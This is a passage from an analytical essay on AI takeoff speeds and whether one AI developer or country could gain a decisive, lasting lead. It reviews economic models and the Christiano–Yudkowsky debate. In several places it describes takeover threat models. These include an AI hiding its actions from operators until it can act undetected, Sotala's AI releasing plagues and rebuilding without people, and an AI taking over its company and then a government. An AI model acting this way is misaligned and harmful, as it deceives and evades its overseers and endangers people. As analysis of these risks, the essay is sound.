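The leader could also take resources that only one party can have. Both developers in the example reached the same ceiling because they had the same number of chips. Ord distinguishes limits on intelligence itself from limits on intelligence per unit of resource. If the second kind applies, a developer with twice the chips and electricity could stay ahead even after both had found the best possible software. Ord's example of a hard limit on resources is the Solar System's single star. Davidson and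 colleagues estimate that capturing all of its energy would allow a billion times more computing than energy collected on Earth would. A leader that claimed most of that energy would have an advantage that no later software could remove. But building at that scale is slow. If the first new chip factories took years, a follower six months behind would have equally good software before the leader had built much.

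The remaining possibility is that the delay itself grows, because the leader's success helps it improve faster. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND report, models two economies competing over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in the model can replace any human worker. The leader's wider use of AI produces experience that improves the AI, and the income pays for more hardware. Thousands of simulations with different assumptions produced two broad outcomes. In one, the spread of technology and the cost of adding capital quickly eroded the lead. In the other, the feedback was strong enough for a modest lead to compound into dominance, sometimes without any recursive self-improvement. In that second case, the follower is on a slower path than the leader, and a country might pull away until it outproduced everyone else. The results apply only if AI works reliably and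 stays under control, which the model assumes.

### Copying shortens the delay and scarce chips lengthen it

Real developers copy one another and own different numbers of chips. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, accounts for both in a model of a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower progresses through its own research and by copying the leader. Its speed is *a* + *δG*, where *a* is the speed of its own research, *G* is the capability gap and *δ* is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. Copying therefore slows as the gap closes. In Gan's baseline, copying closes about 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and supplies 81 per cent of the follower's early progress.

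If the leader stopped, this follower would need 12 months to catch up, twice its original delay, because it would have less and less to copy. Copying keeps a follower close, but once it caught up it would have nothing left to copy and could move ahead only through its own research, which in the baseline runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's speed at the same level and date.

Gan also calculates that if the leader keeps moving at a constant speed *ν*, the gap settles at (*ν* − *a*)/*δ*, where copying exactly offsets the leader's greater speed. Dividing by *ν* turns this into a delay of (1 − *a*/*ν*)/*δ* months. With *δ* at 10.6 per cent, the delay settles at no more than 9.4 months, even for a follower that does no research. If better secrecy halved *δ*, the limit would be about 19 months. A leader moving at a constant speed therefore gains a fixed lead and has to accelerate to widen it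 further.

The six-month delay and the 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nobody has measured the 81 per cent, which is the value that makes the model fit those two figures. If the true catch-up time were closer to six months, copying would account for much less of the follower's progress.

In the limiting case, copying is instant. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that if every laboratory published its results immediately, none could get ahead. Secrecy slows copying, and a company can keep both a model and the method behind it secret. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a game-theory paper on whether AI firms could agree to slow down, assumes that rivals see a firm's progress only after a delay, when it releases a product. The longer that delay, the larger the lead a firm can build before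 anyone responds.

Gan assumes that a developer needs four times the computing power to double its research speed. A follower with a quarter of the leader's chips and no chance to copy would then progress at half the leader's speed. If it started six months of progress behind, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's starting level. After a year it would need another 24 months to reach the leader's new level, and after two years another 36. The delay would grow by a month every month, solely because the leader had more chips. Davidson and colleagues likewise expect that, in an explosion driven by software alone, whoever began with the most chips and the best algorithms would progress faster and reach the more advanced systems first.

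In Gan's model, a follower that had as many chips as the leader but copied nothing would need 4.4 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, compared with 12 months in the baseline. A time lead can also shrink while the capability lead stays the same. If both sides paused research but kept buying chips, the baseline follower would need 12 months to close the gap at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumed after one year, and 5.7 months if it resumed after two.

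### A model with several linked developers

Each developer in these examples either works alone or copies a single leader. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), by Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, models developers that improve one another's research. The model starts with one developer, whose speed of progress is the product of the effort it puts in, a term that falls as discoveries get harder, and a term that rises as its AI gets better at research. The last term takes effect after a delay, because an improvement helps only once it is built into a finished successor.

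Whether the loop sustains itself depends on the number *R* = *χa*/*σ*. The term *a* is how much a small gain in the AI's research ability would raise later research productivity (unrelated to the *a* in Gan's model). The fraction *χ* is the part of that gain that survives testing, training and the rest of development, and *σ* is how quickly further progress gets harder. Like *k* in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, *R* determines whether gains grow or fade from round to round. They grow if *R* is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. Extra money or staff can speed up progress without changing *R*, so rapid improvement alone does not show that the loop sustains itself.

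Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, by how far the cost of a fixed set of tasks has fallen, so steady exponential growth is a straight line. If we ignore the delay and hold effort constant, *R* determines which of the three kinds of growth from the two-developer example occurs. When *R* = 1, the ratio between the leader and a follower on the same path stays constant. The ratio grows when *R* is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

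Because of the delay, a small gain cannot grow at a rate above the natural logarithm of *R* divided by the delay, however much effort a developer adds. With *R* at 1.5 and a delay of six months, the gain would take at least ten months to double.

In Burtsev's simulations, progress gets harder as AI approaches a fixed frontier, so *R* eventually falls below 1. He calls the halfway point to the frontier AGI and the 80 per cent point artificial superintelligence (ASI). With *a* set at 3, *R* rises just above 1 for a while but falls back below it before AGI. The developer reaches AGI after 12.9 years and ASI after 24.7, and a six-month head start hardly matters over the nearly 12 years in between. With *a* at 15, AGI and ASI are less than six months apart. A developer half a year ahead would reach ASI shortly before its follower reached AGI, and the follower would reach ASI six months after the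 leader.

For several developers, Burtsev replaces *R* with a table of how much each developer's gains raise its own later research and everyone else's. From this table he calculates the factor by which a gain grows as it circulates through the whole network. Suppose two laboratories each have an *R* of 0.7 and pass on gains to each other at a strength of 0.4. Each laboratory's loop would die out on its own, but the factor for the two together is 1.1, so their combined loop sustains itself.

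He compares three such networks. In the closed one, the leading laboratory is exactly at *R* = 1, the others are below 1, and the laboratories share little with one another. In the open one, every developer is below 1, but they share a great deal. The global one represents rival blocs that spend more on research but are slower to absorb one another's advances. The table gives the number of years from 2026 until the first developer in each network reaches each point.

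| Network | Research effort | Delay in the loop | First AGI | First ASI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 12.6 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 year | 9.0 | 13.4 | 4.4 |

The open network gets from AGI to ASI in less than half the time the closed laboratories take, despite less effort and a longer delay. A leader that cut itself off to protect its lead might therefore give up gains from its rivals. But Burtsev changes the effort, the delay and the strength of the links together, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of openness.

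He warns that the parameters are illustrative and the dates are not forecasts. He set the timescale so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without any self-improvement, in line with expert surveys, but there is no direct evidence for how strong the feedback is or how quickly research gets harder. The crossing times are also only for the first developer in each network, and measuring a lead would require the second developer's date as well. In the closed scenario, the laboratories' paths gradually diverge as the leader's stronger feedback loop adds to its advantage, but all of them face the same frontier, which stays fixed unless a scientific breakthrough moves it. Because the model assumes this ceiling, it cannot show whether a lead would be permanent.

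Burtsev treats hardware as a separate limit. He supposes that ASI needs 100 times the computing power of AGI and that available computing power grows by about 28 per cent a year. In the run with *a* at 3, two developers with identical software could reach AGI together, one with eight times the computing power AGI needs and the other with twice. The first reaches ASI in 11.8 years, as fast as its software allows. The second has to wait for enough chips and takes about 15.6 years, nearly four years longer.

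## The continuous view, in which rivals stay close behind

The worked example assumed a second developer six months behind the first. Paul Christiano's case for a continuous takeoff is largely about why we should expect that second developer to exist, and probably a third and a fourth. He published it in his February 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. According to Astral Codex Ten, he revisited some arguments Robin Hanson had made years earlier and added new ones. In September 2021 Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in an online chat, and Christiano replied. The published log, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), gives both positions at length.

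Christiano thought the two camps disagreed mainly about what the world would look like when very powerful AI arrived. He expected weaker AI to have transformed it already. As he understood his opponents, they pictured a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

### A test based on economic growth

He turned this into a testable forecast that world output would double within four years before it first doubled within one, and likewise within eight years before it first doubled within two. AI Impacts, which set out to compare the forecast with estimates of past world output, stated the rule generally: before any doubling that takes *n* years, the economy completes one that takes 4*n* years or less.

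If each doubling of output took half as long as the one before, a four-year doubling would be followed by a two-year and a one-year doubling, and output would grow eightfold in seven years. Christiano expected AI capable of producing growth of perhaps 50 per cent a year to arrive some years before AI capable of 100 per cent. He was arguing against a takeoff in which growth would go from 3 per cent a year to 3,000 per cent without a period of 30 per cent growth in between.

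He was less confident in the view than his role in the debate suggests. Astral Codex Ten reports that he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

### The slightly worse system that comes first

Christiano's main argument is that someone will probably build a slightly less capable AI before anyone builds an extremely capable one, because a somewhat worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, and that the slightly less capable AI would have nearly as large an effect on economic growth and military power. He thought this reasoning had a very good record across the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception, since uranium just short of the critical mass does not produce a slightly smaller explosion.

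Much of the argument depends on investors' incentives. Christiano reasoned that if a company can raise $10 billion to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise $5 billion for an AI that merely transformed the world, and to collect enormous profits for six months. Similarly, someone could have spent less, earlier, on a large military advantage and used it to seize the leader's assets before the leader was ready.

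He applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. Before there is AI that is excellent at improving AI, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. At some point people and AI together will do AI research twice as fast as people alone. Christiano expected AI to overtake human researchers when the two were about equally fast, so the next doubling of AI's impact would take something like a year, whereas Yudkowsky's picture implied weeks or less. Research might then double in speed again after six months, and again three months after that. He therefore accepted the acceleration that the previous section worked through, but denied that it would begin abruptly. If one system could run away in a day, he said, an earlier system could have run away in a month, and would have done so first.

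This left Yudkowsky's example of humans, who have achieved far more than chimpanzees even though their brains are similar. Christiano considered it the best argument for a fast takeoff, but a weak one. He argued that natural selection never favoured chimpanzees for being useful or able to do science, and that human science was close to an accidental by-product of the traits it did favour. AI developers do select for usefulness. If the ability to learn almost anything makes an AI much more useful, they will accept a slower and more expensive system to get it, and the ability will first appear in systems that are still weak in other ways.

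### What nearly equal rivals can do

Christiano wrote that an AI at the stage corresponding to a chimpanzee would almost certainly be enough for a decisive strategic advantage if someone introduced it into the world of 2018. By the time such an AI was actually built, however, it would be one of several. The leader's advantage therefore depends on what its competitors have at the time, and a leader far ahead of last year's technology may be only a little ahead of them.

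Issawiki reconstructs Christiano's argument that nobody comes to dominate. The runners-up have AI almost as capable as the leader's, so they can resist with some success, and they soon reach the leader's current level, though by then the leader has advanced too. The notes add that even Christiano would probably expect one party to win suddenly if a self-improving AI appeared in a world that had nothing comparable. His optimism about rivals depends on such an AI having precursors, and on several groups having them.

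Several followers can also combine. In the earlier example of steady growth, a follower six months behind had an AI about 1/2.8 as capable as the leader's. If capability added up, three such followers together would slightly exceed the leader. Some things do add up, such as chips, factories, AI workers doing routine research and the weapons that all of these produce. Others do not, as when three mediocre codebreakers may never break a code that one excellent codebreaker can. Even if capability did add up, the coalition would need 25 members to match the leader once the leader's AI was 25 times as capable as each follower's, as it was near the end of the accelerating example.

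A coalition also has to hold together. Each member would be better off if the others did the resisting, and the leader can offer any of them a share of its gains for staying out. The side with better weapons may even be the one that assembles the coalition, as in the Spanish conquests, when a small force won over many of the empire's subjects. The coalition argument is strongest when the followers are few, strong, and able to see early that the leader threatens all of them.

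If the leader sells access to its best system, its customers, including rival laboratories, can use it to speed up their own work. If it keeps the system to itself, a follower with something nearly as good collects the revenue and spends it on chips and research. Earlier AI would also have already sped up the wider economy. Governments would have had some time to understand what AI could do, and armies and companies would have bought the previous generation of systems and learned to use them. Anyone trying to dominate that world would face much better-equipped opponents than they would have in 2018.

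### Hanson's many small sources

In 2008 Hanson explained why the improvements themselves would come from many places. His debate with Yudkowsky opens with an imaginary company, UberTool, which asks a venture capitalist for money. UberTool has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements private, apart from a few minor patents, and to continue improving its tools until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what evidence would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

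He thought tools often improve one another in short bursts. These bursts usually run out, and by his count at most three in human history were large and lasting enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate.

Hanson argued that Engelbart's team had come closer to the UberTool plan than anyone. In 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and his team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few missing ideas were the problem. He thought that even seeing today's software would not have helped the team much, because a tool becomes effective only after thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

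Yudkowsky answers that Engelbart's team still depended on other companies for most of what it used, which explains the team's failure but doesn't refute Hanson. The harder problem for Hanson is that one company with enough AI researchers might do the work of a whole community. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that a firm could run 10,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher, those copies could produce thousands of small insights without outside help. They would still learn less than the whole world does about how millions of customers use a product, and they would still have to wait for the same experiments. But Hanson's argument that rivals will stay close behind is much stronger while people do most of the research than it is afterwards.

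Hanson also drew on earlier changes in the rate of growth. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any competitor. The first people to adopt farming, and later industry, did much less to shut out other adopters. He attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily, partly because people shared more standards, and took it as a good sign for the next transition. This is only partly reassuring, since by his own account farmers displaced hunters and industry displaced farming. Many groups shared each new way of life, but those that did not adopt it lost a great deal.

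Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor in a field leads the rest. A lead grows when earlier wins help a competitor win again, when the first to arrive can easily seize and defend a valuable resource, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. It shrinks when firms buy inputs from one another, because the winner's suppliers also gain, and when competitors can see and copy each other's work. With more competitors, he noted, the best is usually closer to the second best but further from the average. Yudkowsky agreed with all these factors and added others. He gave most weight to how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of improvement, which he used to explain why human brains took over and Engelbart did not.

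### A jump inside one laboratory

In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky's main reply to the precursor argument was to accept that slightly worse systems will exist but deny that their effects will be only slightly smaller. He argued that a precursor can have most of the technology and still achieve almost none of the result. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became critical, it was almost critical and produced no useful power. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly just a little more slowly than the Flyer. The year before Bitcoin, nobody ran a currency with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

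On self-improvement, he returned to the chain reaction, which dies out at a *k* of 0.999 and grows at 1.001. But growth at a *k* just above 1 is fast only if each round is short, and slow rounds would give a close follower time to cross the same threshold.

Christiano answered that sudden gains come where people have spent little. His example was AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that broke the trend in computer Go. The field had consisted largely of individual programmers until DeepMind arrived with far more resources. He put the resulting jump at something like a few years of progress. By the time AI approaches human level, he argued, companies will have invested so much that the easy improvements will be gone, and anyone trying to leap ahead will be competing with trillions of dollars of accumulated research.

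Yudkowsky doubted that the money would go to the right research. Total research spending can rise smoothly while one team works on the approach that turns out to matter. The first atomic reactor was a small part of all military research, and the Wright Flyer was a small part of all spending on ways to travel. He said Christiano's view requires that nobody can spend $1 billion on the crucial path to advanced AI before someone else has spent $100 million on it. He connected this with the investor Peter Thiel's idea of "secrets", things that can be found out but that hardly anyone yet knows. If every profitable path already had several well-funded companies on it, vaccine factories would have been ready before the Covid-19 pandemic.

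This objection is relevant to whether a lead can last, because the gap between the first laboratory and the second could be large even if the industry as a whole progresses smoothly. Christiano himself expected the size of the visible steps to depend on laboratories' arbitrary decisions about when to release their systems. Outsiders could therefore see a steady series of products while one company kept a much better system private.

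Christiano and Yudkowsky also discussed Nvidia, which makes the chips on which most AI runs. Christiano said that its advantage over competitors let it sell them at about ten times their cost. Yudkowsky said this did not look like Christiano's kind of world. Christiano answered that the market had been too small to attract serious rivals, and he expected Nvidia's margin to shrink and its shares to fall behind those of other companies exposed to AI. He admitted that he had already lost a similar bet over the previous year. Nvidia went on to dominate a very large market for AI chips. Heavy spending failed to erode its lead on the schedule Christiano predicted, though one company's record does not refute a general view.

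Christiano thinks a very sudden takeoff would be likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI in AI research, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day changed their minds. He would also move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending on AI research rose from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

### Does the view assume its conclusion?

Yudkowsky's broadest complaint was about the burden of proof. In his reading, Christiano treats smooth progress as the default, lists the arguments for a jump, finds a way each might fail, and returns to the default. He said one could write the opposite essay, treating a sudden takeoff as the default and requiring proof for every argument for gradual progress.

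Yudkowsky had a more specific complaint about the four-year doubling. For the forecast to come true, someone has to build AI useful enough to double world output, people have to adopt it throughout the economy, and nobody can build the much stronger AI that would end the sequence during those four years. He asked what kind of AI that would be and why its developers would stop there for so long. He also expected regulation to limit its effect on output. He argued that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and that most of the remaining time was spent getting permission to sell it. Similarly, a company with the technology for a true self-driving car might still be waiting for approval when something far more powerful arrived.

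Christiano replied that there was plenty of room for growth in factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and semiconductors. Some governments might forbid building them, but he thought it unlikely that all would.

Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about the four-year doubling, which requires a particular interval between two levels of AI that nobody has much reason to expect. But the case for close rivals does not need the doubling. Whether it happens depends on how much weaker AI changes the economy, while the size of the prize for being first depends on how many groups have the AI. Two laboratories could stay a month apart throughout a takeoff so quick that world output hardly moved until the end. Output could also double in four years while every buyer in the world depended on a single company's AI.

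Another of Yudkowsky's objections does weaken the case for close rivals. An AI can improve smoothly and still cross a sharp threshold in what its surroundings allow it to do. He suggested that an AI able to hide 95 per cent of its actions from its operators would wait, because they would catch it, while one able to hide everything might act at once. Something similar could happen between countries. A nuclear deterrent still works against a missile defence that stops nine warheads in ten, but not against one that stops them all. A follower with nearly the same AI as the leader could therefore miss a threshold that matters, and being close behind would then help it little. Such a defence would still be hard to build and test, as discussed earlier, but the argument that near-equal AI brings near-equal power is weaker in war than in business.

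The two men tried to find a bet that would test their disagreement before a takeoff ended, and mostly failed. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky claimed to have foreseen events without saying in advance what he expected. They came closest on Codex, OpenAI's then-new system for writing code. Christiano expected coding assistants to start out poor and improve a little at a time, with income that might start below $10 million a year and double annually. Yudkowsky said that neither stagnation nor a massive leap would surprise him. Coding assistants did improve release by release, and a large share of programmers now use them, so Christiano was right about the gradual path to wide use. But progress was much steeper than he expected, and his income figure was far too low.

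### Continuous and quick

The continuous view isn't necessarily reassuring, mainly because continuous progress can still be steep. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. The review discusses Tom Davidson's model of a gradual takeoff, in which AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. If the share rose evenly, a follower six months behind would trail by about 13 percentage points during the first stage, a modest disadvantage. In the final year, the same lag would be half the time it takes to go from human-level to significantly superhuman AI.

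In November 2026 Christiano himself predicted much faster progress within a year or two, in lectures presented in full in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that he sees a one-in-three chance that, if nothing slows development, there will be a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. If that led at once to a one-year doubling of world output, it would contradict both the 2018 essay's timing and its forecast that a four-year doubling would come first, because output has not grown nearly fast enough for one. The precursor argument would survive, since the superintelligence would follow a long series of weaker systems that many people already used. The essay never ruled out such a sequence happening quickly, and Christiano had always left a substantial chance that the economic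 forecast would fail.

### A smaller prize

If rivals stay close, being first is still valuable. The leader can charge more than anyone else until a rival matches its product, and its six months of profit might be extraordinary by present standards. It would also have influence, because customers would build their businesses around its systems and governments would want its advice and cooperation. But the leader would have to earn this advantage again with each generation of AI. Users would also get much of the benefit, since a company with several rivals earns much less than the value its product creates.

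Several strong developers would have reasons to bargain that a single dominant one would not. Hanson listed some ways to share the gains: firms could own large shares in one another or form a cooperative, so that they care less about which one wins, and antitrust action could be taken against a company that wins too much. Yudkowsky added binding agreements, made in advance, to divide the proceeds of a risky venture. All of these are easier to put in place while nobody is sure of winning, and easier to enforce while the losers still have something to withhold.

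Christiano acknowledged a drawback of close competition in the essay. In a passage that Issawiki quotes, he warned that a group using its AI in a very restricted way could achieve little of consequence, because others would have AI nearly as good and might not restrict it. A developer far ahead of everyone else could spend months testing its system and keep its lead, but one with a rival a month behind might lose it unless the rival agreed to wait as well. The rivals that are supposed to restrain the leader can do so only if they can control their own AI, which Yudkowsky accused Christiano of assuming without saying so.

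Kokotajlo grants that progress may be continuous but still expects that a modest lead could be enough to win control of everything else.

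## How a lead could become decisive without a sudden jump

Kaj Sotala, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued for part of this view three years before Kokotajlo, in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016). He thought a "hard takeoff", his term for a very fast one, would be enough to produce a decisive strategic advantage but was not necessary, because an attacker needs only one kind of attack that beats its opponents' defences. Sotala thought earlier writers had concentrated on hard takeoffs because an AI vastly better than people at everything would obviously have such an attack, so they didn't need to identify which ability made the attack possible.

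Sotala gives the example of an AI that is only moderately good at logistics and production but whose biological weapons overwhelm human defences. It releases plagues, then rebuilds using drone factories it bought legally and facilities that people have abandoned. Sotala quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier, who says that attackers usually benefit from a new technology before defenders do. Defenders also have to succeed every time, while an attacker has to succeed only once. If attack is that much easier than defence, a small edge in one ability may be enough for a decisive advantage, and how far AI can rise above human level in general matters less.

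Sotala attached two conditions to this. An AI that depends on human power stations gains nothing by destroying the people who run them, so it must be able to rebuild afterwards, unless it believes people are about to destroy it anyway. It also needs an attack that spares whatever it relies on. Countries generally avoid using engineered diseases against each other because these could spread to their own people, but diseases can't infect an AI.

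These conditions limit what the example implies about the benefits of being first. The attacker is an AI with aims of its own, and its plan works because it does not mind killing its owners. A government that wanted to benefit from its lead would need a more selective attack, which probably requires a larger lead. If attack is so much easier than defence, a close follower could also devastate the leader, so neither would have the safety from attack that domination requires.

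### Thirty years of progress in three

Kokotajlo's 2019 essay for AI Impacts starts from Christiano's expectation that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. Even in that case, Kokotajlo saw a chance of 30 per cent or more that a single AI project, or a single AI, would become able to take over the world. He thought an AI with its own goals might do so, but he did not expect a project's human owners to. If they controlled their AI, he thought they might instead use their strength to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects.

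His evidence came from military history. He imagined rating countries' ability to wage war on the Elo scale, on which a chess player who is 400 points ahead wins about 90 per cent of the time. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country would have been at least 400 points ahead of the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. One of his examples was the Germany of 1939 fighting the world of 1910. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, when iron-hulled steamships appeared, and those ships were obsolete a decade or so later. He believed a single ship of each new type could have defeated every ship of the old type combined. If a 30-year lead would have been decisive then, and progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years should be decisive in future.

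A reader objected that the Germany of 1939 depended on imports of fuel and other goods that the world of 1910 could not have supplied, so its tanks would have run out of fuel. Kokotajlo first answered that Germany would have conquered Western Europe before its economy collapsed, but later said the reader might be right. The same reader pointed out that the United States invaded Afghanistan with a technological lead of roughly the size Kokotajlo described and still failed politically. The objection about imports matters more for AI, because Kokotajlo's comparison sends a whole country back in time with its factories and trained army, while a project that pulled ahead in AI would have to build its advanced designs with existing industry.

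Kokotajlo's toy model shows how one project could get far ahead without innovating faster than everyone else combined. Each project can publish its innovations or keep them secret, and can use all public innovations plus its own secret ones. Suppose the world publishes 1,000 innovations a year, while the leading project finds 100 and the second finds 90, and both keep theirs secret. After five years the leader can use 5,500 innovations and the second project 5,450. The leader has produced less than a tenth of the total, but it can use more innovations than anyone else, and its advantage grows every year.

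To gain a decisive advantage this way, the leader must keep its secrets. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only a little while research became many times faster, because people working in ordinary companies and governments would still be guarding the secrets. He did not expect investors to become much more impatient either. DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year for its parent company, so a leading project might go five years without selling anything that rivals could copy. England had tried by law to keep its early industrial technology at home, but entrepreneurs and spies smuggled out the blueprints. Kokotajlo thought a single project would leak far less than a whole economy. Rivals could pool their research against the leader, but he doubted they would manage it, because AI research depends on talented people talking face to face, which is harder to arrange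 between countries than an embargo. If they succeeded, their coalition would itself be a project with a chance of a decisive advantage.

In the scenario Kokotajlo found plausible, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff, and the first is a year ahead of the second. Leaks, spies and sales cut this lead to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of progress in the industrial era, but at his own multipliers of 10 to 100 they equal only 5 to 50 years. They would reach his 30-year mark only if progress ran at least 60 times as fast as in the industrial era.

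### Counting in ideas and counting in months

A few months after publishing the essay, Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in the time a follower needs to catch up. In the example above, the leader is 50 innovations ahead after five years. The second project gains 1,090 a year, so it would reach the leader's present stock in 17 days. If everyone then began to innovate ten times as fast, the second project could make up the same 50 innovations in less than two days.

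He illustrated this with two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This represents projects that hoard all their discoveries, as in the earlier example of two developers on the same path. But suppose the leader makes only 10 per cent of its new discoveries itself and takes the other 90 per cent from public research. In the analogy, most of the acceleration then comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a takeoff is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a thirty-year one would have been during the twentieth century.

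One reader asked whether the power to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo thought it might. The original argument would still not hold, because a three-year lead at the old pace contains only a tenth of the ideas in a thirty-year lead. The leader would have to make its hoard of ideas ten times as large.

In his review, Kokotajlo keeps two of his earlier claims, that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in such a takeoff and that leads of this size are fairly common today. He drops the claim that the leader has a good chance of keeping its lead. He sees a strong automatic force against a decisive advantage wherever many projects contribute to progress. He thinks one company could still overcome this force if it did about 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

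We can test that figure with a simple calculation. Suppose the leader hoards everything it finds, everyone else publishes, and nobody leaks or rediscovers a secret. If the leader makes a share *s* of all innovations and progress is steady at its new, faster rate, its lead grows by *s*/(1 − *s*) years each year. Kokotajlo considers a lead of 3 years decisive if progress is 10 times as fast, and 0.3 years if it is 100 times as fast. The table shows how long a leader that starts level with its rivals would need to build such a lead.

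| Leader's share of innovations | Lead gained per year | Time needed at 10 times the pace | Time needed at 100 times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.11 years | 27 years | 2.7 years |
| 30 per cent | 0.43 years | 7 years | 8 months |
| 50 per cent | 1 year | 3 years | 4 months |

A 30 per cent share would be enough within a year if the takeoff ran at 100 times the pace, but would take seven years at 10 times the pace. Leaks and rediscovery would lengthen all these times. A three-year head start from before the speed-up would help little, since it would be worth less than four months at 10 times the pace and 11 days at 100 times.

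Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead and easily win a war, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that he had pictured a company taking over the American government through lobbying and activism, which its AI had made much more effective, rather than by fighting it. This would probably happen after the AI had taken over the company.

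### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also become dominant through economic growth. Tom Davidson examined this route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he called speculative. If AI and robots could do all work, a country could turn output into more labour, which would produce more output. Growth might then speed up as the economy got larger, and the largest economy would pull away. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth that much.

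His formula for a country's output is *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is its starting output and *k* measures how strongly output feeds back into growth. This can be written as 1/*Y* = 1/*Y*₀ − *kt*, so every country moves along the same curve, and a smaller country starts further back. As with the two developers in the worked example, the time lead therefore stays constant while the ratio of outputs grows. If one country starts with 60 per cent of world output and a bloc has the other 40 per cent, then by the time the country's output has grown about 200-fold, the bloc's has only tripled, and the country produces 99 per cent of the total.

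The leader must start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade with one another as a larger bloc and outgrow it. The United States has about 25 per cent. Davidson points out that Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and estimates that a similar rise, with US output growing eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

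No country makes everything it needs, so a sudden end to trade would be expensive. Even the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print advanced chips. Davidson imagines that the break cuts every country's output to a third. A leader that produced more than half of the world's output before the break would still do so afterwards, and later in the takeoff it might recover within weeks. It could also separate gradually, or use the threat of separation to bargain for terms that let it keep pulling ahead.

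Members of a winning bloc might also fear being abandoned in turn. If 51 of 100 equal partners can abandon the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later abandon the remaining 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government would be able to stop any part of it from breaking away.

His most serious doubt concerns the spread of technology. Countries behind the frontier can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did when they grew much faster than the United States in the twentieth century. In AI, he believes, OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how its performance improved with more computing. Trade would also spread physical technology. American AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the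 United States. An AI company might show German workers how to make better robots in German factories, and those robots would then be in Germany. If several American companies competed for this business, German firms might keep much of the profit.

The leader's government would have to forbid many of these sales, although each one would make the country richer. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through "a concerted and well-coordinated effort to prevent technological diffusion". He doubts that the United States would exclude other democracies, because doing so would make its own citizens poorer and many of them would find the aim repugnant. A small group that had seized power might do it. He thinks the United States and its allies are more likely to extend their current controls on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian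 countries.

Even an economy with 99 per cent of world output might not keep that share, because the followers would catch up once growth reached the limits of technology, as they did in the example with a ceiling. Davidson again answers that the leader could claim the Sun's energy while still ahead. A country with 90 per cent of world output would need to take only 90 per cent of that energy to keep its share. He leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent could claim nearly all of it. Others might see the danger early and insist on their portion, which would leave the leader with a permanent majority but not domination.

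Davidson also asks whether one company could do this alone. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, for example by buying most of the world's AI chips, and would then have to build more physical capital than everyone else owns before the monopoly ended. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital. A company that started with $1 trillion and had nine months could exceed that by doubling its capital every month, which would bring it to $512 trillion. Davidson had estimated that just after AI matched human workers, the stock of factories and robots would take about a year to double. He later decided that better AI could shorten this considerably, but still expected such a company to fail.

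### Can followers copy quickly enough?

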